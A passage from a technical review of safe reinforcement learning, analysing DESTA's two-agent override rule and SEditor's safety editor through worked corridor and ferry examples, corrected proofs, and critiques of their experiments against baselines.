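Hold the Task Agent to a fixed policy π₁, and let V(s) be the highest return the Safety Agent can expect from state s. V is never positive, because the Safety Agent's rewards are all penalties. Letting the Task Agent act is worth

W(s) = Σ π₁(a | s) [ −L(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum averages over the Task Agent's actions. Taking over is worth

M(s) = max over b in A_safe of [ −L(s, b) − c + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) V(s′) ].

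The Safety Agent takes over when M(s) ≥ W(s), that is, when the value of its best safe action, minus c, is at least the value of waiting. Taking over now does not commit it to staying in control, because V(s′) is the value when it chooses again at the next step.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, one cell per step, and cannot stop or turn back. Cell 0 has a side door to a safe room. Cells 1 and 2 have walls on both sides, and cell 2 has an open hatch in the floor, which carries a safety cost of 10. The Task Agent always goes straight. The discount factor is 0.9 and the intervention cost is 3.

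| Robot's position | Value of letting it go on | Value of taking over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cell 0, beside the door** | 0.9² × (−10) = −8.1 | −3 | Take over and use the door |
| **Cell 1** | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | −3 − 9 = −12 | Let it go on |
| **Cell 2, at the hatch** | −10 | −3 − 10 = −13 | Let it go on |

The Safety Agent intervenes once, two steps before any harm, and does not override the robot where doing so would achieve nothing. A rule that compared only immediate harm would never intervene, because there is none to prevent in cells 0 and 1, and an override in cell 2 would come too late. A safety layer that predicts one step ahead, like that of Dalal and colleagues, would not detect the hatch until cell 1, where the robot no longer has an exit.

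The discount factor limits how far the Safety Agent looks ahead. If the last exit lies n steps before the hatch, waiting is worth −10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is worse than −3 only for n up to 11. With the exit 12 steps before the hatch, the Safety Agent lets the robot go on to certain harm because the discounted harm is only 2.8. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 119 steps. A designer who wants early action against distant hazards therefore has to consider γ as well as c.

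Mguni and colleagues call their version of the rule an "obstacle condition". The obstacle is M(s), which V(s) can never fall below because the Safety Agent always has the option of taking over. The Safety Agent acts in the states where the two values are equal. The published formula applies a step function to M − V, which is never above zero, so the function must equal 1 at zero. Under some conventions it equals 0 there, and the Safety Agent would never act.

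### Seeing the proposal

In the 2021 version, the rule averages over the Task Agent's actions, as W(s) does above. The 2023 revision describes a Safety Agent that first observes the proposed action. The revision's formula is less clear, because the left side contains only the state while the right side includes the proposed action.

Observing the proposed action as well as the state matters when the Task Agent's policy is random. Suppose the Task Agent goes straight on in 30% of runs and uses the side door in the rest. Waiting in cell 0 then has an average value of 0.3 × (−8.1) = −2.43, which is better than the −3 from intervening. A Safety Agent that observes only the state therefore never intervenes, and the robot reaches the hatch in 30% of runs. A Safety Agent that also observes the proposal intervenes only when the robot is about to go straight on, so the robot never reaches the hatch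 and the average value is 0.3 × (−3) = −0.9.

If the Task Agent proposes going straight half the time, a Safety Agent that observes only the state overrides it on every run and incurs a penalty of 3 each time. Half of those overrides are unnecessary, and a Safety Agent that also sees the proposal can avoid them, which reduces the average penalty to 1.5. Against a fixed Task Agent, seeing the proposal can never make the Safety Agent's best response worse, because it could always ignore the proposal.

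The revision changed several other things:

| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention cost** | Proportional to the action, κ·a | A constant c in the objective, but c(a) in the pseudocode |
| **Convergence theorems** | None | Three, with the Task Agent's policy fixed |
| **Task Agent in the pseudocode** | Stores the executed action | Has no stored data and no learning step |
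| **Test environments** | T-junction, Lunar Lander, Safety Gym | Shortest Safe Route, Lunar Lander, Frozen Lake |

### How much an optimal Safety Agent must help

The rule has a consequence that the paper does not state. Let H be the expected discounted harm when the Task Agent acts alone. With an optimal Safety Agent, let H′ be the remaining harm and N the expected discounted number of interventions. The Safety Agent could earn −H by never intervening, so its best response must earn at least that much:

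−H′ − cN ≥ −H, and therefore H′ ≤ H − cN.

On average, each intervention must reduce expected harm by at least c, with both harm and interventions discounted. The number of interventions, N, also cannot exceed H/c. In the corridor, H is 8.1, so the limit is 2.7 interventions, and one is enough.

This result suits the use that Mguni and colleagues recommend, in which a designer adds a Safety Agent to an existing controller. The result guarantees that an optimal Safety Agent does not increase expected harm, but not that the remaining harm is small. For example, an optimal Safety Agent lets the robot reach the hatch if c is 9. The inequality also does not limit the loss of task reward, which the Safety Agent's objective leaves out.

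### Why repeated guesses converge

W and M depend on V, which in turn must satisfy

V(s) = max{ W(s), M(s) }.

The 2023 version solves this equation by value iteration. The *Bellman operator* for this problem, T, takes a guess for V, calculates W and M from it, and returns the larger of the two in each state.

Suppose the first guess is 0 everywhere in the corridor. The first round changes the value of cell 2 to −10, and the second changes the value of cell 1 to −9. In the third round, the Safety Agent can compare −8.1 with −3 at the door, so the value there becomes −3. The information about the hatch moves back one cell per round, and after the third round the values stop changing.

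The proof that this works in general uses Shapley's contraction argument. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the resulting versions of W differ by at most γd, and so do those of M, because the safety costs and c are the same under both guesses. The larger of W and M then differs by at most γd too.

With γ = 0.9, the largest error therefore falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the value used in all the revised paper's experiments, this reduction is guaranteed only after 459 rounds.

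### Errors in the published operator

Mguni and colleagues describe the operator correctly in words, but their equations need several corrections. Most visibly, they write R, the symbol for task reward, where the Safety Agent's penalty −L belongs. Taken literally, this would make the Safety Agent maximize task reward, as the Task Agent does, with c subtracted each time it acts.

The misplaced R may have come from LICRA, a single-agent method by Mguni and colleagues that uses nearly the same operator and the same sequence of theorems. In LICRA, R correctly stands for the agent's own reward. The revised DESTA paper cites LICRA, but this explanation of the error is an inference.

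In the operator as printed, the intervening action also comes from π, the Task Agent's policy. Waiting and taking over would then lead to the same actions, but taking over would incur an extra penalty of c, so the Safety Agent would never intervene.

The appendix contains a different error. It calculates the value of waiting using the best action for the Safety Agent instead of an average over π₁. In the corridor, this would assume that the robot goes through the door by itself, so waiting would be worth 0 and the Safety Agent would again never act.

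One inequality in the proof is also false. It bounds the difference between the value of intervening under one guess and the value of waiting under another by γ times the difference between the guesses. If the guesses were identical, intervening and waiting would then be equally good in every state. The contraction argument does not need this inequality, since it only involves comparing each option's value under one guess with the same option's value under the other.

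With these corrections, the first theorem is sound, because the Safety Agent faces an ordinary MDP when the Task Agent's policy is fixed. The theorem holds for any fixed Task Agent policy and gives the Safety Agent's best response to it. It does not prove that the agents will converge when both are learning.

### The Q-learning theorem

If the kernel P is unknown, the Safety Agent can use ordinary Q-learning, with R₂ as its reward and the null action ∅ among its choices. It takes over when the Q-value of some safe action is at least Q(s, ∅). If the Task Agent is fixed, the Q-value estimates converge under the usual conditions.

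Mguni and colleagues use a different update, which moves the estimate towards either the value of intervening or the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, whichever is larger. The value of intervening contains an average over P, so implementing the formula literally would require the model that DESTA is meant to work without.

The update also takes its maximum after observing the next state. Suppose going straight on leads to a hatch in the next cell that is open half the time and carries a safety penalty of 10 only when open. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × (−10) = −4.5. Taking over is worth −3, so the Safety Agent should intervene.

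The published update compares each outcome with −3 separately:

- If the hatch turns out to be open, it takes the larger of −3 and −9, which is −3.
- If the hatch turns out to be closed, it takes the larger of −3 and 0, which is 0.

The estimate therefore settles at the average, −1.5. That would be the right value if the Safety Agent could check the hatch before deciding, but it cannot. The obstacle condition now fails too, because the value of intervening, −3, never reaches the estimate. The Safety Agent therefore does not intervene and loses 4.5 on average, when intervening would have limited the loss to 3.

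The proof of the theorem is wrong because it swaps an average and a maximum, which is valid in general only if the next state is certain. LICRA's update has the same form. Ordinary Q-learning with the null action avoids the problem, so the Safety Agent can still learn a best response to a fixed Task Agent, although the published proof does not show this.

### Too many states for a table

For large environments, the third theorem replaces the table of values with a weighted sum of chosen features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest edge. Write Q* for the true values and ΠQ* for the weighted sum closest to them. The theorem states that learning converges to a weighted sum Q̂ with

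‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖ / √(1 − γ²).

The double bars denote a root-mean-square error that weights each state by how often it occurs. At a discount factor of 0.9, the learned values can be at most 2.3 times as far from the true values as the best weighted sum is. At 0.99, the factor is about 7.1.

The factor comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The error of Q̂ is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. One side is the unavoidable error ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖, and the other is the distance between Q̂ and ΠQ*. The contraction makes that second distance at most γ times the hypotenuse, so

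‖Q̂ − Q*‖² ≤ γ²‖Q̂ − Q*‖² + ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖²,

and rearranging gives the bound.

A small average error is a weak guarantee of safety, because dangerous states may be rare. Suppose the values are wrong by 100 in a dangerous state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, and exact everywhere else. The root-mean-square error is only 1, but the Safety Agent may still make the wrong choice in the dangerous state.

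The argument also has a gap. It follows a 1999 proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy for optimal stopping, where an agent decides only when to end a process and collect a payoff. In DESTA, the process continues after an intervention, so the learner also has to estimate the value of the next state, which may rarely occur in the data. The proof requires that averaging over next states never increases the root-mean-square error. This is true for the transitions that produced the data, but it can fail for the different transitions an intervention causes.

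### What the algorithm stores

In the experiments, Mguni and colleagues trained the intervention policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), as a separate learner with two actions, "yes" and "no". They did not use the obstacle condition to decide when to intervene because they found that learning the intervention policy and the value functions together that way was unstable. The third theorem nominally covers their Algorithm 1, but the algorithm they ran uses neural networks and three SAC learners, which none of the proofs cover.

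What each learner can discover depends on what the algorithm records. The revised pseudocode keeps two sets of records:

| Learner | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe action policy** | The executed action, whoever chose it | −L − c(a) on every step |
| **Intervention policy** | "Yes" or "no" | −L, with c(a) subtracted if it intervened |

The pseudocode calculates the Task Agent's reward but does not store it or update the Task Agent, so it describes training a Safety Agent for a fixed policy. According to the accompanying text, when both agents are trained together, all the policies can use the same records of state, executed action and next state.

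Such records do not include overridden proposals. A Task Agent that learns from them may therefore, like the ferry's, keep proposing the dangerous action, and the Safety Agent incurs the penalty c each time it overrides.

This is an inference from the description of the records, and Mguni and colleagues do not test it. A large enough data store would keep the records from before the Safety Agent began to intervene. If those records dropped out, the Task Agent's estimate for the dangerous action would depend on how its network generalised from other actions.

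Storing the proposal instead would correct the estimate. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state, not on its whole policy. DESTA meets that condition as long as the Safety Agent's policies stay fixed.

The intervention policy has a different problem, which is that its record of a "no" leaves out the action the Task Agent then took. Suppose the Task Agent used to go straight on in the corridor but has since learned to use the door. In the old records, a "no" is still followed by reaching the hatch, so the Safety Agent may keep overriding a Task Agent that no longer needs it. Records that include the executed action remain valid after such a change, because the result of an action does not depend on who chose it.

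The intervention policy in the pseudocode observes only the state, so the algorithm as printed implements the 2021 rule, not the version that responds to each proposal.

There is another mismatch in how the safe action is chosen. SAC estimates future value by assuming that the policy being trained will also choose the next action, so the safe action policy learns as if it would always stay in control. The pseudocode is consistent with this, since it applies the penalty c(a) to that policy even on steps when the Task Agent acts.

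In a corridor with two side doors, one leads to an empty room and the other to a room with an open stairwell. The safe action policy could steer around the stairwell, so both rooms are equally safe under its control and it may choose either. If the Task Agent would head for the stairs once it regained control, the empty room is better. The correct operator accounts for this because V(s′) includes the option of handing control back. The algorithm's safe action policy does not account for it, so the intervention policy may have to intervene again in the stairwell room and incur c a second time.

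### The experiments

The 2021 version tested DESTA at a T-junction, in Lunar Lander and in a Safety Gym environment. The revision kept only Lunar Lander and added two simpler environments, a network of one-way routes and a grid.

| | Shortest Safe Route | Lunar Lander | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Reach a goal through a one-way network | Land a spacecraft between two flags | Cross a grid to a goal |
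| **Task reward** | 100 at the goal, −5 per step | The game's score | 100 at the goal, −1 per unsafe state |
| **Safety cost** | 100 with probability 0.5 at each node in the unsafe zone | Charged for moving too far sideways | 10 per dangerous state |
| **Intervention cost** | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Training steps** | 70,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

Mguni and colleagues compared DESTA with the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, SAC, and constrained policy optimization (CPO). They report using five random seeds per algorithm for the route and lander tasks. They present most results as learning curves rather than tables of final scores.

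In Shortest Safe Route, the shortest path crosses the unsafe zone. The best safe path takes six steps and earns a return of 100 − 30 = 70. DESTA reached this return sooner than every baseline, while the other methods went through the unsafe zone for its higher task reward. DESTA uses SAC as its underlying algorithm, and Mguni and colleagues take SAC's poor result on its own as proof that DESTA makes it safer.

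SAC may instead have failed because its safety penalty was too small, or because it had not finished learning. Passing through a single unsafe node has an expected safety cost of 50, so even an unsafe route that reached the goal in two steps would average only 90 − 50 = 40, well below the safe route's 70. A single agent whose reward was reduced by the full safety cost should therefore choose the safe route too. For SAC, PPO and TRPO, the experimenters deducted a "scaled" cost from the reward but did not give the scale.

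The same environment was also used to test adding a Safety Agent to an existing controller. In one case, the Task Agent was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, which calculated the next node from the robot's current position without considering safety. With a Safety Agent added, it clearly beat the baselines, but DESTA with a Task Agent that learned from scratch did almost as well.

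In another case, Mguni and colleagues first trained SAC on task reward alone, which produced an unsafe policy. They then used that policy as the Task Agent and trained DESTA around it. The combined system reached the goal safely and quickly. These tests are closest to the theory, since Dijkstra's algorithm in particular does not adapt while the Safety Agent learns. They are good evidence that an override can repair an unsafe policy in a small network where the safety cost is known.

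Lunar Lander has no built-in definition of safety, so the experimenters counted a violation whenever the craft moved more than a fixed horizontal distance from the origin. They ran 32 evaluation episodes after every 1,000 training steps. DESTA had the best score and the lowest evaluation cost, and its cost per step was the lowest throughout training. Its results varied little between seeds.

However, the landing pad is at the origin, so a Safety Agent that keeps the craft "safe" by preventing sideways drift also guides the learner towards landing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how DESTA handles a real conflict between the two objectives.

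Mguni and colleagues credit the result to the Safety Agent's deterministic actions, which they expected to be more precise than random exploration. However, the pseudocode samples those actions from a distribution, and the paper does not compare a deterministic Safety Agent with a randomised one.

Frozen Lake tests the separation of the objectives more directly. The agent has only a 70% chance of receiving the goal reward, which makes the task reward noisy. An agent with a combined objective must estimate safety and this noisy reward together, whereas the Safety Agent learns from the safety cost alone. DESTA solved the task faster and more stably than the baselines and had the lowest safety cost. If separating the objectives explains this lead, the lead should shrink without the noise, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

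A heat map of 1,000 training episodes shows frequent interventions in the upper left of the grid, where the agent starts. The agent can go right or down from there and reach the goal for the same reward, but going down leads into danger. The Safety Agent learned to send it right on the first step, before any harm occurs, as in the corridor example. The map doesn't show what share of visits to each state led to an intervention. Every episode starts in the upper left, so even random interventions would produce a bright spot there.

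### Whether the split caused the gains

DESTA has three learners where its baselines have one, a separate decision about when to intervene, and different rewards for its two agents. It also uses SAC, which learns repeatedly from stored data. PPO, TRPO, CPO and the Lagrangian baselines mostly discard data after learning from it, so they usually need more steps. SAC's reuse of data could account for part of DESTA's advantage in runs of 70,000 or 100,000 steps. None of the baselines with an explicit cost constraint used SAC.

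LICRA's separate timing decision improved learning even though its agent has a single objective. When Mguni and colleagues added it to ordinary PPO, the average final score rose from 19.60 to 26.40 on a portfolio problem, from 0.24 to 2.63 in a driving simulator, and from 49.77 to 58.84 in a modified Lunar Lander. Unlike DESTA's tasks, these tasks rewarded doing nothing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to DESTA.

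A fairer test of DESTA would keep its three learners, its override and its stored data but reward both agents with task reward minus a penalty for safety cost. If this version did as well as DESTA, the benefit would come from the override and the extra learners. If it did worse across a range of penalties, that would be evidence for separating the objectives. Comparing DESTA with a constrained version of SAC would also help, since it would remove the difference in how the algorithms use data.

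DESTA also does not test the effect of the intervention cost, c. Under the rule, the Safety Agent in the corridor should intervene for any c up to 8.1 and never above that. LICRA has a comparable test, in which a car on a single-lane road incurs penalties for driving too slowly in three zones, with a larger penalty in each successive zone. As the fixed cost of accelerating or braking rose, the learned policy concentrated on avoiding the largest penalty. Repeating DESTA's experiments with several values of c would show whether its separately trained intervention policy follows the rule.

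The published runs would be difficult to reproduce. For Shortest Safe Route and Lunar Lander, the table of settings lists an update rate of zero for the slow-moving copies of SAC's value networks. If the table is correct, those copies would never change.

The evaluations also leave the Safety Agent in place, so they measure the safety of the combined system. This is the relevant measure if the Safety Agent stays on after training, but it does not show whether the Task Agent stopped proposing dangerous actions or the Safety Agent kept replacing them. Counting the Task Agent's unsafe proposals throughout training would show which happened, without exposing the system to additional harm.

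## A safety policy that also counts lost task reward (2022)

SEditor, which Yu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2022, penalizes its safety policy for the task reward it gives up. DESTA's Safety Agent instead incurs the same intervention cost c whether an override slows the task slightly or ruins it. SEditor's safety policy also adjusts every proposed action, by an amount that may be close to zero, whereas DESTA's Safety Agent either accepts or replaces each one.

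### Propose and edit

SEditor's counterpart to the Task Agent is the *utility maximizer*, and its counterpart to the Safety Agent is the *safety editor*. Each step works as follows:

1. The utility maximizer observes the state s and proposes an action a₁.
2. The safety editor observes both s and a₁ and chooses an edit Δ.
3. The environment receives the executed action a = clip(a₁ + 2Δ), where "clip" cuts off anything outside the allowed range.

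Suppose steering runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). An edit of 0 leaves the proposal unchanged, and an edit of 1 turns hard left into hard right. Without the factor of 2, an edit of 1 would only turn hard left into straight ahead. The factor lets the editor overrule any proposal, and adding the edit to the proposal makes it easy for the editor to leave the proposal unchanged. This is useful in environments where the robot is usually far from any obstacle, so most proposals are already safe.

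Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted task reward if the environment receives action a now and the two policies act together afterwards. Let Q_c(s, a) be minus the expected discounted safety cost, so that higher is better for both. The objectives are

utility maximizer: maximize E[ Q(s, a) ]

safety editor: maximize E[ −d(a, a₁) + λ Q_c(s, a) ],

where d measures how much the edit has changed the proposal. The multiplier λ rises and falls with the violation rate, as in the Lagrangian method.

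Like DESTA, SEditor stores executed actions, but the utility maximizer's update passes each new proposal through the editor and evaluates the resulting action. In the harbour example, the utility maximizer would learn that proposing "fast" leads to a slow crossing, which a Task Agent trained on DESTA's records might not learn. Action aliasing can still occur because proposing "fast" and proposing "slow" may both lead to the same slow crossing.

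Training a policy through its safeguard may work less well than treating the safeguard as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches using TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Training through the safeguard did clearly worse on three of four tasks, and several runs failed to converge. However, their safeguard was a fixed projection onto the safe set, so the result may not apply to an editor that learns.

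### What the editor pays for an edit

Safety layers usually measure d as the squared distance between the two actions. Yu and colleagues use the loss of task value instead:

d(a, a₁) = max(0, Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a)).

This is a *hinge loss*, which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. An edit that does not reduce task reward has zero loss, however large the edit is.

In the harbour example, suppose the ferry proposes a fast crossing, λ is 1, and the editor can slow the ferry down or call either of two tugs. The task reward is 2 with the slow tug and 7 with the quick one.

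| Editor's choice | Lost task value | Safety cost | Editor's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let it go fast** | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| **Slow it down** | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Call the slow tug** | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Call the quick tug** | 3 | 0 | −3 |

SEditor's editor calls the quick tug, whereas DESTA's Safety Agent is indifferent between the tugs. If there are no tugs, the editor slows the ferry.

When the loss is positive, the editor's objective is

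−Q(s, a₁) + Q(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a).

The editor cannot change Q(s, a₁), because the utility maximizer has already proposed a₁. The editor's objective therefore reduces to Q + λQ_c, as Yu and colleagues point out. A single Lagrangian agent has the same objective, so the safety policy must again trade off task and safety.

When the loss is zero, only λQ_c remains. Both cases fit into one expression, because maximizing the editor's objective is the same as maximizing

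min( Q(s, a), Q(s, a₁) ) + λ Q_c(s, a).

The editor's objective counts task value in full up to the value of the utility maximizer's proposal and ignores any excess, so the editor has an incentive to preserve that value but not to improve on it.

Because an editor of this kind counts lost task reward, it lets the ferry with the hospital patient go fast unless λ exceeds the single agent's threshold of about 124, whereas DESTA's Safety Agent sends the tug regardless. With SEditor, the designer sets a permitted violation rate instead of c.

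### Two reasons for splitting the policy

If the editor ends up weighing task against safety anyway, why have two policies? Yu and colleagues give two reasons.

One argument for a separate safety policy is that its shorter planning horizon should make its problem easier and faster to learn. Avoiding an obstacle may take a quick reaction or a few steps of foresight, while reaching a goal can take hundreds of steps. The experiments do not test this directly, because both objectives use the same discount factor of 0.99. The hinge loss also weakens the argument, because an editor that has to protect task value depends on long-range estimates too.

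The paper's other reason is "guarded exploration." A single agent that hits an obstacle receives a penalty and may learn to avoid the whole area. With two agents, the editor changes the utility maximizer's unsafe move to a nearby safe one, and the utility maximizer keeps exploring from there.

To illustrate this, they drew 100 paths on one map at each of four stages of training. A single Lagrangian policy avoided the obstacles after 10% of training but stayed in a small region, so it took a while to find the goal. SEditor soon explored the gaps between obstacles, then refined its routes through them. An unconstrained learner found the goal at once but drove over the obstacles in its way. The pictures fit the explanation, though they cover only one map.

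### Why the task policy has to keep learning

Yu and colleagues trained both policies from scratch. They discuss starting from a pretrained utility maximizer, but say it must keep training because the editor changes the results of the maximizer's proposals, and therefore which proposals are best. Mguni and colleagues, by contrast, recommend DESTA for adding safety to a fixed, pretrained policy.

Suppose a pretrained robot always takes the short path at a fork. That path crosses a gap, and the editor learns to stop the robot there, so the robot now earns no task reward. A longer path is worth 6. Because the editor stops the robot at the gap, neither path leads to harm any more. The editor counts task value only up to the value of the robot's proposal, which is now 0, so it has no reason to redirect the robot at the fork, and the robot stops at the gap on every run. A utility maximizer that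 was still learning would switch to the long path and earn 6.

The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different goals. DESTA's guarantee for a fixed Task Agent covers expected harm but not task reward, so the robot stuck at the gap does not contradict it.

More recent evidence from driving favours editing an existing policy. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) adds a branch that intervenes based on estimates of how safe and recoverable the current state is, and compares this with retraining all the policy's parameters for safety.

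| | Original policy | Edited policy | Fully retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe in the 244 scenarios where the original was unsafe** | 0 | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| **Safe in the 1,464 scenarios where the original was safe** | 1,464 | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| **Safe overall** | 86% | 92% | 57% |

Retraining fixed nearly as many failures as editing did, but it caused so many new ones that the policy ended up less safe than before. These counts measure only safety, so they don't show whether a driving policy that adapted to its editor would make better progress.

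### The tests and the scores

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 tasks from Safety Gym and two car-racing tasks. In Safety Gym, a "point" or "car" robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box, on either an easier or a more crowded map. Each contact with an obstacle is a violation. In one racing task, the car must stay on the track, and in the other it must avoid obstacles but may leave the track. The maps and tracks change randomly every episode, so the agent cannot memorize where the danger is.

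Yu and colleagues permitted a violation rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or once every 2,000 steps, which is a fiftieth of the usual Safety Gym limit. To make this limit achievable, they gave the robots a sharper range sensor, because the standard one detects only the centres of objects and leaves blind spots.

They scored each method by its *safety-weighted utility*:

min(1, permitted violation rate / actual violation rate) × (task score / task score of unconstrained SAC).

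A method that matches SAC on the task but violates the constraint ten times as often as the limit allows scores 0.1. Being safer than the limit earns no bonus. A score above 1 means the method beat SAC on the task while staying within the limit.

The baselines were SAC, Lagrangian PPO, the constrained on-policy method FOCOPS, and a Lagrangian SAC with a policy network twice as large. Each method ran with nine random seeds.

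| Method | Safety Gym, mean of 12 | Racing, stay on track | Racing, avoid obstacles | Mean of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC, no constraint** | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Lagrangian PPO** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **FOCOPS** | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| **Lagrangian SAC, doubled policy** | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| **SEditor** | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

On four of the car robot's tasks, SEditor succeeded about as often as SAC with up to 200 times fewer violations. It was also the only method to meet the limit on the racing tasks by the end of training. Because it met the limit, its score of 0.57 on the obstacle course means that it earned a little over half of SAC's task reward, so avoiding the obstacles greatly reduced its reward. Part of the loss came from cutting sharp corners. The car had not learned to steer precisely enough around obstacles in a bend, so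 it left the track and missed the reward for the tiles it skipped.

PPO and FOCOPS, which do not reuse stored data, met none of the limits on Safety Gym. On an original Safety Gym task with the usual, looser limit, all the Lagrangian methods were safe enough, but SEditor scored higher on the task. After 10 million steps its task score was about 27, compared with 23 for the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, 17 for Lagrangian TRPO and 13 for Lagrangian PPO. This comparison covers only one task, and the other methods' scores come from earlier papers.

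### One policy of doubled size

The doubled Lagrangian SAC is the most informative baseline. It uses the same underlying algorithm, data reuse and method for updating λ as SEditor, and it has roughly as many policy parameters as SEditor's two networks combined. If SEditor's advantage came only from having a bigger network, the doubled policy should have matched SEditor. DESTA's experiments include no equivalent baseline.

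The doubled policy scored 0.67, compared with 1.10 for SEditor. On Safety Gym, about three-quarters of the gap comes from the four box-pushing tasks, where SEditor averages 1.46 and the doubled policy 0.58. On the other eight tasks, SEditor averages 0.96 and the doubled policy 0.83. The pushing scores also depend on SAC's performance, which is in the denominator. SEditor's 1.78 on the hardest pushing task for the point robot partly reflects a weak SAC result.

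SEditor's lead over the doubled policy shrinks with more training. After 10 million steps on Safety Gym, SEditor scores 1.04 and the doubled policy 0.89, but the doubled policy is ahead on two tasks and level on three. Yu and colleagues report that both methods had stopped improving by then, and conclude that the split improves the final result as well as the speed of learning. Their data support this for these tasks, though much of SEditor's early lead came from learning faster.

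Even when the parameter counts match, SEditor has two sources of random exploration where the doubled policy has one, and it builds each action in two stages. A further control would keep the proposer and the editor but train both on Q + λQ_c, to separate the benefit of two networks from the benefit of two objectives. Yu and colleagues write down this joint objective before arriving at their own, but they do not report a run that uses it.

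### Changing the loss and the edit

Two ablation experiments each change one component to test SEditor's other design choices. The first replaces the hinge loss with the squared distance between actions. In the second, the editor outputs the final action instead of adding an edit to the proposal. The results reverse between the two sets of tasks.

| | Safety Gym | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared distance instead of hinge loss** | About as good | Much worse; almost no progress on the obstacle course |
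| **Direct output instead of an added edit** | Clearly worse on the task | About as good |

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the edits. In a Safety Gym pushing task, most edits were close to zero, so an editor that starts from the proposal has little to change, and the distance between two similar actions roughly indicates how much their values differ. On the obstacle course, the edits were often as large as the range allowed.

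In one episode, the car returned to the track with an obstacle straight ahead. The utility maximizer proposed steering left, and the editor steered right. The actions were far apart, but going right was no worse for the task, so the hinge loss was zero. A squared distance would have penalized the editor heavily for this harmless correction. Later, with the car at the edge of the track, a slightly gentler turn put the next reward at risk, so the hinge loss was large even though the distance between the actions was small.

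SEditor is given no prior information about danger, so like DESTA it violates the constraint while it learns. Even after learning, its violation rate occasionally oscillates around the limit. The recorded failures include a robot that clipped a vase with a rear tyre after most of its body had cleared it, and another that was going too fast to avoid a moving obstacle.

### Related designs since 2022

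Yu and colleagues criticize DESTA's agents for "hardly any communication or cooperation" but did not test the method. In their 2023 revision, Mguni and colleagues describe a Safety Agent that does see the proposed action, but they did not include SEditor among the baselines. Neither paper therefore compares the two methods on a shared benchmark, and the later evidence comes from designs that resemble one or the other.

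Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the most similar method, SMAC, in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*. SMAC also trains a "risky" policy that ignores safety and a second policy that sees the proposed action and adds a correction. They report that SMAC kept a hovering drone within its constraints and outperformed standard baselines, in simulation and on real hardware. But SMAC penalizes the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, a penalty that failed on Yu and colleagues' racing tasks. It also estimates task value in a new way, which could account for some of the improvement.

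Other designs differ in how much the safety side should care about the task:

- *Guardian* (2025) pairs a freely exploring learner with a guardian that projects its actions onto a safe set. It reports record results on Atari games and safety tasks, and credits the separation of exploration from safety.
- *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns from stored data and switches between a policy that maximizes reward and one that minimizes cost. Switching between these two handled changing cost limits well. Policies trained on mixtures of reward and cost needed extra weights to tune, so the main experiments left them out.
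- *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a penalty on the output of its learned safety filter. Without the penalty, the filter still worked on a pole-balancing task, but it restricted the controller more than necessary and task performance fell.

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest later comparison with a single policy, using humanoid robots doing flips. It trains one policy to complete the flip, one to abandon it and land on the feet, and one to fall with as little damage as possible. At every step, learned predictors estimate whether the flip or the landing is still achievable. The robot continues the flip if the predictors judge it achievable, otherwise tries to land on its feet, and falls only if they judge neither achievable.

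Ju and colleagues compared the three-policy system with a single network trained on the flip reward minus λ times the damage. They also trained single networks to imitate a version of the system that always picked the right policy. The three-policy system beat the strongest of these alternatives on both task success and head impact.

The imitation result suggests that conflicting rewards are not the only problem with a single network, because the imitators learned from correct decisions and had no rewards to balance. This is only indirect evidence about SEditor, since the flip policy stays fixed and the system switches between policies instead of editing actions.

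### Separate interests or one objective

Under the hinge loss, the utility maximizer does not gain by exaggerating to an ideal editor, as people do in negotiations. Its best proposal is the action with the highest Q. A proposal affects the editor only by capping the task value that the editor counts, and a higher cap never leads the editor to choose an action with less task value, except when the editor is indifferent.

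When the proposal already has the highest Q, no action exceeds the cap, so the editor maximizes Q + λQ_c over all actions. If this holds in every state, the executed policy is what a single agent would learn from the reward R − λL. This derivation assumes exact values, a fixed λ and an editor that optimizes perfectly. Yu and colleagues prove no theorems, but the result is consistent with SEditor's lead shrinking with more training.

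DESTA has no such equivalence. When the Safety Agent cannot see the proposal, the result is a permanent tow. A single agent would not choose this for any value of λ, because a slow crossing is just as safe and earns more reward.

SEditor also falls outside the classical definition of a Markov game, in which each agent has a fixed reward function, because the editor's penalty for lost task reward depends on Q, which changes as the policies learn. A designer could make it a Markov game by rewarding the utility maximizer with R and the editor with R − λL. Both agents would then benefit from task reward, and their rewards would differ only by the editor's penalty for harm, which λ scales.

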